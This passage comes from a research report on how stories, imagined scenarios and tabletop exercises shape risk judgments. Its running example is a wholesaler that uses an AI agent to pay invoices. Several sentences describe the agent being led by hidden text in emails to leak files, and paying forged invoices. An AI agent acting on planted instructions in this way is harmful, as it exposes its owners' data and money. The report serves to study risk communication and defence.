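| Psychological closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The machine made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but its effect on policy attitudes, relative to the experts' stories, was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. So a presenter who makes a risk feel close can't count on changing what the audience wants to do about it.

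Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's attitudes to it. This is plausible, but the researchers also changed the attitude questions between the experiments. The first experiment had only two, and one was how much the participant had personally benefited from US science over the past decade. A story about a waiting list seems unlikely to change anyone's answer to that. The second had seven, which fitted the topic more closely.

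The comparison with the experts' story is also better controlled in the second experiment. In the first, one group imagined its own care going wrong while the other read about a stranger's cure, so the stories differed in much more than whether they were personal.

People who knew little about the issue were easier to move. In the first experiment, the machine's advantage over the experts' story among people unfamiliar with science funding was 0.55 standard deviations on closeness and 0.32 on attitudes. Among the rest, it was 0.16 on closeness and almost zero on attitudes. The satellite results showed a difference in the same direction, but it was statistically clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. The wholesaler's managers have never used an agent, and probably few have settled opinions about hidden text in emails, so this evidence suggests they are among the people a personal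 story would move most.

Absorption in the story again explained little, and it added nothing to the AI's effect once the researchers had accounted for closeness. The amount of the AI's text that a participant had accepted also made no difference. The worry in the stories came from the participants, and the AI mostly added settings and physical detail.

The participants' comments help explain what closeness consists of. About a third of the favorable comments on the satellite story concerned real dependencies that people hadn't noticed before, such as card payments that need satellites to work. The wholesaler's managers might similarly realize, while imagining a bad week, that their agent can see every supplier's bank details.

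Other comments were more critical. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave for both the first story's success and its failure. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Two people found false details about their own lives in the suggestions, including a call to an aunt who had died. Some became so interested in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

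Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask participants how likely a satellite attack was. Their system starts with the attack having happened, much as a tabletop exercise does, and describes what it would mean for one person. A security firm could use similar software to write the wholesaler an incident involving its own suppliers and invoices, and the story would probably feel just as personally relevant however rarely the agent leaked. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that their system could make invented risks feel personally relevant. They measured everything immediately after the task, so nobody knows how long the effects last. They also can't say whether the personal details, the ready-made opening or the act of writing contributed most to the effects.

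### Messages about AI risk

Two studies measured how people react to warnings that very advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This risk is very different from invoice fraud, but the studies have the advantage of covering a technology whose risks people can't look up in past accident records.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. These were AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, an emotional scenario of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI. The magazine article didn't mention catastrophe and served as the comparison. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with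 nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. The four readings did not differ significantly in their effects, although readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

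Field takes the result as support for the view that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. That may be true, but the survey was too small to establish it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups this small, a simple comparison of two readings would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any of the As-If Machine's effects on policy attitudes. Asking each person before and after the reading helps detect smaller effects, but probably not enough to reveal a vividness effect of ordinary size. The results make a very large effect on experts unlikely but provide little evidence about a small one.

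Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a clearer shift in views among a different kind of audience. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

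Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much people had heard of the topic before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
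|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

As with science funding, the newcomers changed their estimates most. The self-described experts changed theirs in the opposite direction, although this amounts to two people out of ten. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so they were further apart after an hour of shared discussion.

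The study had no control group. The event very probably caused most of the change, since little else could have happened to the audience in that hour. But the cause could have been Soares's arguments, the company of people who had chosen to attend such a talk, or a feeling that a higher number was now the expected answer, and the study can't separate these. The survey's anonymity should have eased that last pressure a little. One of the two researchers was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. The audience was already far more worried than most; AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% to a similar question in 2023.

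Confidence rose along with the estimates, most of all among people who had known little about the topic. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs, but people who have heard one well-organized case for an hour may feel more certain whether or not the case is right. The event made its audience's estimates more accurate if Soares is right, but less accurate, despite their added confidence, if the AI researchers' 5% is nearer the truth. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. This ratio compares two hypotheses about which way people's answers move after a talk. It isn't evidence about the chance of extinction, though readers who know the term from Bayes' rule could take it that way.

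### Managers and right answers

None of the participants in these experiments had to approve a budget or explain a loss to a board. *Stories vs Statistics* (2018), a paper on anecdotes in managers' decisions, notes that most earlier research had tested non-professionals on unfamiliar tasks, and that training and professional duties might reduce the influence of an anecdote. However, training and duties may not remove that influence. Giberson, in *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win*, describes a closely related paper on accounting decisions, in which anecdotes had an overwhelming influence even alongside relevant and authoritative statistics. The influence weakened somewhat when the researchers encouraged a more scientific outlook or asked people for counterarguments.

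Real managers can also ask questions, which the participants mostly couldn't do. The wholesaler's finance manager can call the security firm and ask how many runs it took to get the recording. Colleagues can then object, or overreact together. We can't learn from experiments on individual readers which is more common.

These experiments also rarely have a right answer to score people against. There is no agreed right level of support for science funding, and nobody yet knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. But a laboratory can measure how often an agent leaks files under fixed conditions. Researchers could show one group of managers a recording of the agent leaking a price list, tell a second group how many test runs there were and how many ended in a leak, give a third group both, and ask everyone to estimate the leak rate under those conditions. Comparing each group's estimates with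 the measured rate would show whether the recording made people more accurate, and whether managers who have the count still use it after watching the recording.

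## Experiments on imagining a scenario and judging how likely it is

Most people in those experiments received a finished message, but in a tabletop exercise the wholesaler's managers picture the fraudulent invoice, explain how it got past the agent and say what they would do next. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining and explaining an event changes people's estimates of its likelihood. They mostly tested students, on events such as elections, illnesses and football seasons, so it is uncertain how strongly the results apply to managers.

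### Picturing the outcome

People rarely have statistics at hand when they judge a probability. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often go by how easily they can remember or construct an example, which they called the availability heuristic. This shortcut is reasonable because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic* describes a test in which people received a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or the reverse. Of the 99 people tested, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous names appeared more often.

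*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although they all knew the scene was hypothetical. Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. Because the two groups imagined opposite outcomes, the gap between them is probably larger than the effect of imagining one outcome instead of none.

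In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that was the defending champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record. If managers behave the same way, an exercise could lead them to expect "a serious incident" without changing their estimate of how many payments will go wrong next year.

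Imagining something can also change what people do. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985, reprinted 2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, mention that homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when offered it.

Sherman and colleagues tested what happens when an event is hard to picture by asking people to imagine having a disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely when they were hard to picture. People apparently took their own difficulty as a sign that they would not get the disease. An agent that slowly puts hundreds of invoices under the wrong tax code is much harder to picture than stolen money, which is easy, so an exercise about the tax problem could leave managers less worried than before, even if that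 problem is more likely than theft.

The same difficulty can arise when people have to produce many examples. In a 1991 experiment that Kitzmann and Mistele describe, Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves less assertive than those asked for six, presumably because the last few were hard to recall. A facilitator who asks for twelve ways the agent could lose money may therefore reassure the managers by accident.

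### Explaining how it happened

Exercises also ask people to explain events. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early experiment in which people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although the participants knew the event was hypothetical, they came to think the patient was more likely to do what they had explained.

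Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). On his account, people who explain an outcome temporarily assume that it is true and then check how well it fits what they know. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what they look for next. They become more confident in that outcome and less confident in other possibilities, which they never check in the same way. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should have this effect.

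A tabletop exercise is such a task because its participants take the incident as given. The managers work out how the fraudulent payment could have happened under the company's controls, and few have reason to ask why the payment would have failed.

Telling people that a story is fictional may not undo its effect on their beliefs. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe a 1982 experiment by Anderson, who showed people invented data on firefighters' appetite for risk and their success in the job. Some people explained why risk-takers would make better firefighters, and others explained why they would make worse ones. Anderson then told them that the data were fictional. People who had written an explanation still believed in the relationship more strongly than people who had not. Hirt and Markman mention another of Anderson's studies, in which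 the extra confidence was still there a week later.

### Why a longer story seems likelier

Each detail added to a scenario is one more thing that has to be true. The conjunction rule of probability theory says that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. People who break this rule commit the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) documented the fallacy in dozens of problems with more than 3,000 participants.

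In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The table gives the average answers, along with those for an oil question and for a flood question that they put to students. The averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high guesses than ordinary averages are.

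| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for the cause and the outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (forecasters) | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

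The forecasters who read about Poland gave an answer more than three times as high, although relations could have broken down for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred. That higher number then raises their estimate for the whole story.

One reasonable objection to this experiment is that no forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Someone who had not thought about Poland might learn from the question of a plausible route to a diplomatic crisis, and a higher estimate would then be sensible. The same is true of a manager who hears about hidden text for the first time.

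But people also make the error when they see both versions and there is nothing to learn. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer cannot be right, but 58% chose it. In another group, where the age belonged to a different man, chosen separately, only 29% made the error. Much of the error therefore seems to come from how well the two facts fit together, which also makes a good scenario convincing.

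Suppose the wholesaler's exercise uses an incident with four steps, and that the managers agree on the chance of each step in the coming year, given that the earlier ones have happened:

- A criminal sends the company a forged invoice: 80%.
- The agent matches the invoice to a real order: 50%.
- The amount is below the limit at which a person must approve it: 50%.
- Nobody notices until the money has left the bank: 60%.

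The chance of the whole incident is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12%. Each step has at least a 50% chance, and a manager who went by how plausible the steps felt might say 60%, the average of the four. The facilitator then adds that the criminal got the order number from a supplier's hacked mailbox. This makes the story more convincing because it explains why the invoice matched. But if criminals get the number this way in 40% of such frauds, the chance of this exact story falls to 4.8%.

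The wording of the question greatly affects people's answers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in the heart-attack problem, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Asking first what percentage of the men were over 55 reduced that share to 31%. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of asking for percentages reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%. Thinking about a group of people seems to make it much clearer that one group is part of the other.

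The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The heart-attack figures support a weaker version of this argument, since some people still made the error when asked about frequencies. Other remedies were less effective in Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, which describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people still answered wrongly after researchers explained the rule or turned the question into a bet. An agent incident may be closer to the heart-attack problem, because managers can at least picture 1,000 similar companies and ask how many would get through all four steps.

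### The causes that nobody mentions

The 12% is the chance of only one kind of loss, the fraud. Suppose there are also twenty ordinary ways to lose money, such as a duplicated payment or a misread currency, each with an independent 1% chance of happening that year. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Including the fraud, the chance of a loss is about 28%. A manager who left the exercise thinking only about the fraud, and believing it had a 20% chance, would overestimate the risk of fraud but underestimate the total risk.

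Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios are well suited to outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, but not to outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

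A list of causes can mislead people in a similar way. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. They showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

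The missing causes still existed, so the second group should have moved all of those cars to "all other problems". If the first group put 30 cars on the three missing branches and 8 on "all other problems", for instance, the second group should have put 38 there. It did add cars there, but too few. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who know more about a subject make this error less, but still don't correct for it completely. The wholesaler's managers know a lot about invoices and very little about agents, so a security firm's slide listing four ways an agent can fail would probably seem fairly complete to them.

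Warning people about the problem may not help much either. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, and traced the errors partly to how much people had heard about each cause and how easily they could remember or imagine it. Participants couldn't avoid these biases even when the researchers told them to. According to Kitzmann and Mistele, 80% of people in one survey thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed about twice as many. News reports cover a selected sample of deaths, much as the security firm's recording shows a selected sample of runs. These results make it doubtful that managers would allow for what was left out just because a presenter added "this is only one example".

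### What people pay to avoid

Naming causes also affects how much people will pay. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked consumers to make hypothetical insurance choices. Fox, in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reports that people would pay more for a policy that covered a hospital stay for "any disease or accident" than for one that covered a stay "for any reason". The second policy covers everything the first does, so it can't be worth less. Presumably the words "disease" and "accident" reminded people of specific ways to end up in hospital. A security firm could probably charge more for "protection against hidden instructions and forged invoices" than for "protection against any loss caused by your agent".

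Professional experience does not reliably prevent this. In a study by Fox and colleagues, options traders priced simple gambles correctly by multiplying each prize by its probability. When they had to judge the probabilities themselves, for bets on share prices, they still asked relatively higher prices for more specific events because their probability estimates were inflated.

People can make odd decisions even when they judge a probability accurately. Fox reports an experiment in which people found a mild electric shock about as unpleasant as losing $20, yet would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money. People also react more strongly when a danger goes from impossible to 1% than when it goes from 1% to 2%. The security firm's recording produces the first kind of change because it shows only that a leak can happen. Managers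 who had never considered a leak may spend heavily to prevent one, even if they correctly conclude that leaks are rare.

Fox also gives an example from outside the laboratory. In November 1989, a Memphis newspaper reported that Iben Browning, a climatologist who sold long-range weather predictions to businesses, expected an earthquake on the New Madrid fault around December 3, 1990. The region's last major earthquake had been in 1812. The article quoted earthquake experts who rejected the forecast, but people forgot their objections. Organizations held emergency drills, many residents made plans to leave, and sales of earthquake insurance rose sharply. The fault may already have justified buying some of that insurance, but the buyers had learned nothing new about the risk.

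### Setting one story against another

Explaining an outcome can make it seem too likely. Researchers had often asked people to "consider the opposite", which reduced this bias. Hirt and Markman found in three experiments that explaining any plausible alternative also reduces it, even one that is not the opposite of the first outcome.

Hirt and Markman also wanted to know why this works. People who have explained two opposite outcomes might average the two, or they might get confused and choose the middle of the scale. Both would lead to an answer in the middle, so Hirt and Markman used events with several possible outcomes, where these possibilities would lead to different answers. Their results suggest that explaining a second outcome makes people realize the event is less predictable than they had thought, and that they then consider other outcomes they weren't asked about.

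For the wholesaler, a useful second scenario might be a year in which the agent pays every invoice correctly, or one in which it catches a forgery that a tired clerk would have approved. Two more frauds with different criminals would probably help less, since the money is lost in those too. The happier scenarios would also have to be believable. A second scenario may still leave some of the bias in place. In Anderson's firefighter experiment, people who explained both relationships still leaned towards the one they had explained first. Anderson got equally good results by asking people to describe both possibilities before they saw any data, which suggests that the managers could usefully discuss an uneventful year before they watch the recording.

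Scenario planning is the corporate version of this remedy. Managers develop several different accounts of the future, without trying to predict which will happen, and avoid favoring one until they have examined more than one. Litchfield and Fan noted that rigorous studies of the method were scarce, although academics and practitioners broadly agreed that it could make managers more willing to consider alternatives. They also pointed out a tension between two of its aims, giving managers several good explanations and getting them to delay a decision while they investigate. A manager who already has several good explanations may see no reason to wait.

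Litchfield and Fan studied the effects of coming up with more than one explanation for a problem, using a fictional burger chain called Big Bite. A district manager of about 100 restaurants complains that employees steal food, and insists that the restaurant managers can't be to blame because the problem is the same everywhere. Some participants explained the problem once, while others gave more than one explanation, either in turn or side by side, all without a list of answers to choose from. People who gave multiple explanations produced better and more detailed alternatives, and were more willing to put off acting while they looked for information. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they did not need more data, which offset some of the benefit.

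This result is a problem for an organization that feels thoroughly informed after running three scenarios about its agent. The experiments also measured how people approached a problem, with no correct answer to check them against, so they are better evidence that running several scenarios broadens a discussion than that it produces an accurate probability.

The set of scenarios can also bias estimates. Fox describes research in which people's estimates drifted towards an equal share for each possibility they had in mind. With two possibilities, such as "our agent will be attacked" and "it won't", this pulls the estimate towards 50%. If a consultant presents three futures and two are disasters, managers may drift towards a two-thirds chance of disaster only because of how the consultant divided up the future. Fox's alternative is to think about a large class of similar cases. An air passenger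 can reflect that there are over 20,000 domestic US flights a day, so if a hijacking happens today, the chance it is on their flight is about 1 in 20,000. The passenger still has to estimate how likely a hijacking is, but is less likely to start from 50%.

Some researchers doubt that probability is the right standard. *Conviction Narrative Theory* proposes that when people can't list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, they reason with narratives instead. They choose the story that feels like the right explanation of what they know, then use it to imagine what could happen next. This may well describe how managers decide about a new technology. But whether a story feels right depends partly on features that mislead people in these experiments, such as a neat cause or an easily pictured ending. The wholesaler can also count at least some of what it needs to know.

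Imagining a scenario seems to help more when people also receive the facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research by Sinclair and colleagues during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of the risk. In another of their studies, imagining a personalized scenario increased the perceived risk of viral transmission only for older adults. The health researchers had infection data to give their participants, and the wholesaler would need a comparable figure for its agent before the same method could work.

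## What tabletop exercises have been shown to change

If imagining an incident makes it seem more likely, the wholesaler's managers may well leave their tabletop exercise more worried about invoice fraud than before. An exercise can also change other things, because colleagues spend an hour discussing their own company and then write down what to fix. Researchers have evaluated many cyberattack and disaster exercises, but they have mostly measured how participants felt afterwards, sometimes what they knew, and very rarely how people performed in a real incident.

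### How an exercise runs

Planners start with an objective. At the wholesaler, it might be to find out whether staff could stop the agent's payments within half an hour. The planner then writes a scenario that requires staff to do this, such as a fraudulent payment discovered on a Friday afternoon, and prepares the injects. An inject can skip ahead ("it is now Monday morning"), so an hour can cover an incident that lasts for weeks. After the discussion, the managers review their decisions in a debrief and then agree on a list of actions.

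In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) draw on their work at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and advise planners to look at incident reports or talk to staff before writing an exercise. In their experience, designers who skipped this step chose topics they found interesting instead of gaps their trainees had. A security firm writing the wholesaler's exercise could easily make the same mistake by choosing hidden text in emails when the company's real weakness is that nobody checks new bank details.

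Most exercises follow a fixed script. The Masaryk team's software can instead release injects when a team reaches a milestone, such as blocking a suspicious internet address, so a team that acts early faces different events from one that hesitates. Designers find this hard because they have to decide what will happen if participants don't do what was expected. Some exercises have stalled because no team took a step that the designer considered obvious. This annoys the instructor, but it is useful to learn that the step wasn't obvious to participants.

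Trainees at Masaryk consistently wanted a longer debrief than the timetable allowed. Vykopal and colleagues think that most of the learning happens in the debrief, and warn that participants may otherwise leave with an experience but nothing specific to do. An action like "The finance manager will get the bank's out-of-hours number by Thursday" is specific enough for somebody to check, unlike "Improve oversight of the agent."

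An exercise could have at least seven kinds of effect, and each needs different evidence.

| Possible effect | Example at the wholesaler | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps found | Nobody knows who can switch the agent off | The gap is real, and somebody closes it |
| Knowledge | Managers learn which accounts the agent can use | A test with right and wrong answers |
| Confidence | Managers feel able to handle a fraud | A questionnaire |
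| Coordination | Finance and IT agree on who calls the bank | Observation of the two departments at work |
| Risk judgment | Managers change their estimate of the chance of fraud | A comparison with a measured rate |
| Spending | The company buys monitoring software | A comparison with similar companies that held no exercise |
| Later performance | Staff stop a bad payment sooner | Response times in real incidents |

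### Evaluations of cybersecurity exercises

Research on cybersecurity exercises is limited. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and found 14 that met their criteria. Three of these dealt with assessing participants, and only one proposed a structured method, in which observers score how timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective a team's actions are. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through a discussion or survey afterwards, and none reported using specific research methods. The review therefore doesn't estimate how much an exercise improves people's performance.

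*From Paper to Platform* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a classroom study from Masaryk University of an exercise that 91 computing students took in three yearly groups. Each team acted as a university's incident responders after several employees had typed their passwords into a fake website. The designers adapted the story from a real attack on their own university.

In the 2023 session, 12 teams reached an average of 8 of the 14 main milestones. Every team blocked traffic from a suspicious address, but only two-thirds also blocked outgoing traffic to the compromised website. Five teams forgot to communicate with the affected employees. These students had just finished a course on the subject, so the instructors learned specifically what to teach better.

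The exercise provided much less evidence about its own effect on the students. Of the 36 who took part that year, 35 considered the scenario realistic and 29 found it useful for practical work. One student contrasted a clearly specified task with "having to figure out everything by yourself". But nobody tested the students before and after, and there was no comparison group. The results can't easily show the benefit of better software either, because the average had been 10 milestones a year earlier, when the software was worse, and different students took part each year.

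Borchers et al. studied what predicts success during such exercises among 76 learners in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. They rated the kind of thinking each task required, from remembering a fact to drafting a document, and compared it with the thinking in the team's emails. Each step of mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 2, lowered the odds of completing the task by about a third. They gave a missing email the largest mismatch score, so part of this effect may come from teams that never got to a task. The model's ratings explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The study measured success as completing the exercise's tasks, so the wholesaler still wouldn't know whether a team that did well would cope with a real fraud.

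The Masaryk team's experience is broader than these two studies. Between October 2024 and March 2026, it ran 25 exercises with a reported 743 participants. That total probably counts many people more than once, because four of the exercise types took place in one course over the same two years, with 109 to 113 participants each. The number of different people is probably nearer 400. Vykopal and colleagues saw more engagement and collaboration, but they had no comparison group and drew their lessons from questionnaires and from discussions among eight instructors.

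Exercises for working professionals have the same problem. In *Scenario-Based Incident Response Training* (2023), Angafor, Yevseyeva and Maglaras report on an exercise they ran over Microsoft Teams in a large organization that had moved to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Švábenský and colleagues, the 20 participants then answered a survey about their awareness of protective measures and how complete the organization's own measures were. Angafor and colleagues conclude that well-designed exercises raise security awareness among managers and IT staff. That is plausible, but a survey taken only afterwards can't show how much the participants already knew. Their answers about missing protections are more useful, because the organization can check them against its actual systems.

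In another study, which Vykopal and colleagues summarize, 90 decision-makers from various sectors took part in six ransomware exercises lasting 20 to 70 minutes. The participants found the exercises valuable but too short.

### Evaluations of emergency exercises

Hospitals and emergency services have practiced for disasters much longer than companies have practiced for cyberattacks. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, reviewed 29 studies from roughly the previous ten years. Only about four had a comparison group that could show the effect of an exercise or a course, and none measured performance in a real event. Mahdi and colleagues found no evidence of a long-term benefit to emergency preparedness, and they note that knowing about a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it.

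The review contains even less about tabletop exercises in particular. According to the review, most exercises around the world are tabletops, but only three of its 29 studies clearly describe one. The others cover drills, full-scale exercises, computer simulations and training courses. One of the few randomized trials, with 60 nursing trainees in India, found that discussing cases taught disaster preparedness better than simulation exercises did, even though simulations are more realistic.

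Other reviews contain more favorable comparisons. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes an experiment in which 40 nursing students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either a simulation or a workshop. Both groups improved, and the simulation group did better on retained knowledge and practical skills. According to *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, lectures improved preparedness more when trainers combined them with tabletop exercises, but this may be because the people who got both had more training.

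Knowledge and confidence can also change independently of each other. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-hour session for 18 trainee emergency doctors in New Jersey. The doctors managed an imagined disaster at a local sports arena, with patients represented by index cards and a limited supply of ambulances and ventilators. Before and after the session, they answered eight multiple-choice questions on disaster medicine and rated their confidence in handling such an event.

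The doctors' average score hardly changed, from 63% to 64%, while their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. A hospital that measured only confidence would have recorded a clear success. Everyone who answered the second survey considered the exercise an effective way to teach. But only 13 people answered it, and the first survey had also gone to doctors who didn't attend, so the comparison is rough. The organizers cared more about teamwork than about facts, and the doctors may have gained skills that the questions didn't cover.

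This was also the second such exercise for this group of trainees, yet all 22 people who completed the first survey said they felt unprepared. Some may have missed the earlier session, but for any who attended, its effect on their confidence had not lasted.

### An exercise two months before a real attack

Studies of exercises rarely include a real event, because disasters seldom follow an exercise closely enough for anyone to trace the effect. The Manchester Arena bombing of May 22, 2017 is an exception, because health staff in the region had taken part in two large exercises two months earlier. The bombing killed 22 people and left 116 needing medical treatment.

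The first, Exercise Elsa, was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly senior commanders, with about 400 imagined casualties. The second, Exercise Socrates, ran in real time a week later. Staff dealt with an imagined suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester airport, sent simulated patients to hospitals, and practiced receiving them. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among the region's hospitals.

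In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared the 36 who had taken part in an exercise with the 50 who had not.

| What respondents reported | Took part in an exercise | Did not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
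| Rating of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |
| Rating of command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Rating of internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |

Of all 18 measures of this kind, only people's ratings of their own training showed a statistically significant difference. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but they didn't rate their own performance, or their organization's, significantly higher. They were, however, more likely to say that the response had revealed limits in their emergency plan (86% against 64%) and that they understood how the organization would deal with these limits (89% against 62%).

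The survey could have missed a real benefit. With groups of this size, it would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. People who had not taken part in an exercise also worked alongside colleagues who had, and some said this helped them, which would shrink any gap between the groups. However, staff were not randomly assigned to the exercises, and the keener ones may have volunteered, which could widen the gap.

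The interviews provide better evidence than the ratings because they link the exercises to specific decisions. The new casualty plan was still under development when the bomb went off, and one interviewee said that managers would not have used it that night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Another had learned to keep operating space free for head injuries and believed this had saved lives. Staff had also found and fixed problems with the blood supply. These accounts are detailed enough to take seriously, but Skryabina and colleagues go too far in calling their results "strong objective evidence", since they relied on what staff remembered and nobody compared response times or deaths with and without the exercises.

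Of the 28 respondents who had attended the live exercise, Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Only 5 of the 13 who had attended the tabletop exercise, Elsa, said the same of it. Three of those 5 had attended both exercises, so the evidence for the tabletop exercise alone comes from two people. However, Elsa was mainly for commanders and most respondents did hands-on work, so the survey may have reached few of the people Elsa could have helped.

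Live exercises can also reveal problems that a discussion misses. *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* reports that when a trauma center brought in 103 people made up to look injured, staff felt more stress and found several problems that earlier tabletop exercises had not revealed. At the wholesaler, a manager might say in the meeting that the company would call the bank, but someone who actually calls at seven in the evening may find that nobody answers.

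### Games about spending on security

None of these evaluations measured what organizations spent afterwards. Two games come closer to measuring this by having players choose defenses on a limited budget and see the results. They aren't tabletop exercises in the usual sense, but they let researchers watch how people make the decisions an exercise should improve.

In *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2019) asked experienced professionals and less experienced students to run a simulated company's cybersecurity. Defenses take time to build in this game, so a player who waits for an attack before investing gets the protection too late. Over 1,479 runs, the professionals understood this delay no better than the students did, but they were better at learning from repeated play to invest early. When attacks came at unpredictable times,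 both groups made similar mistakes.

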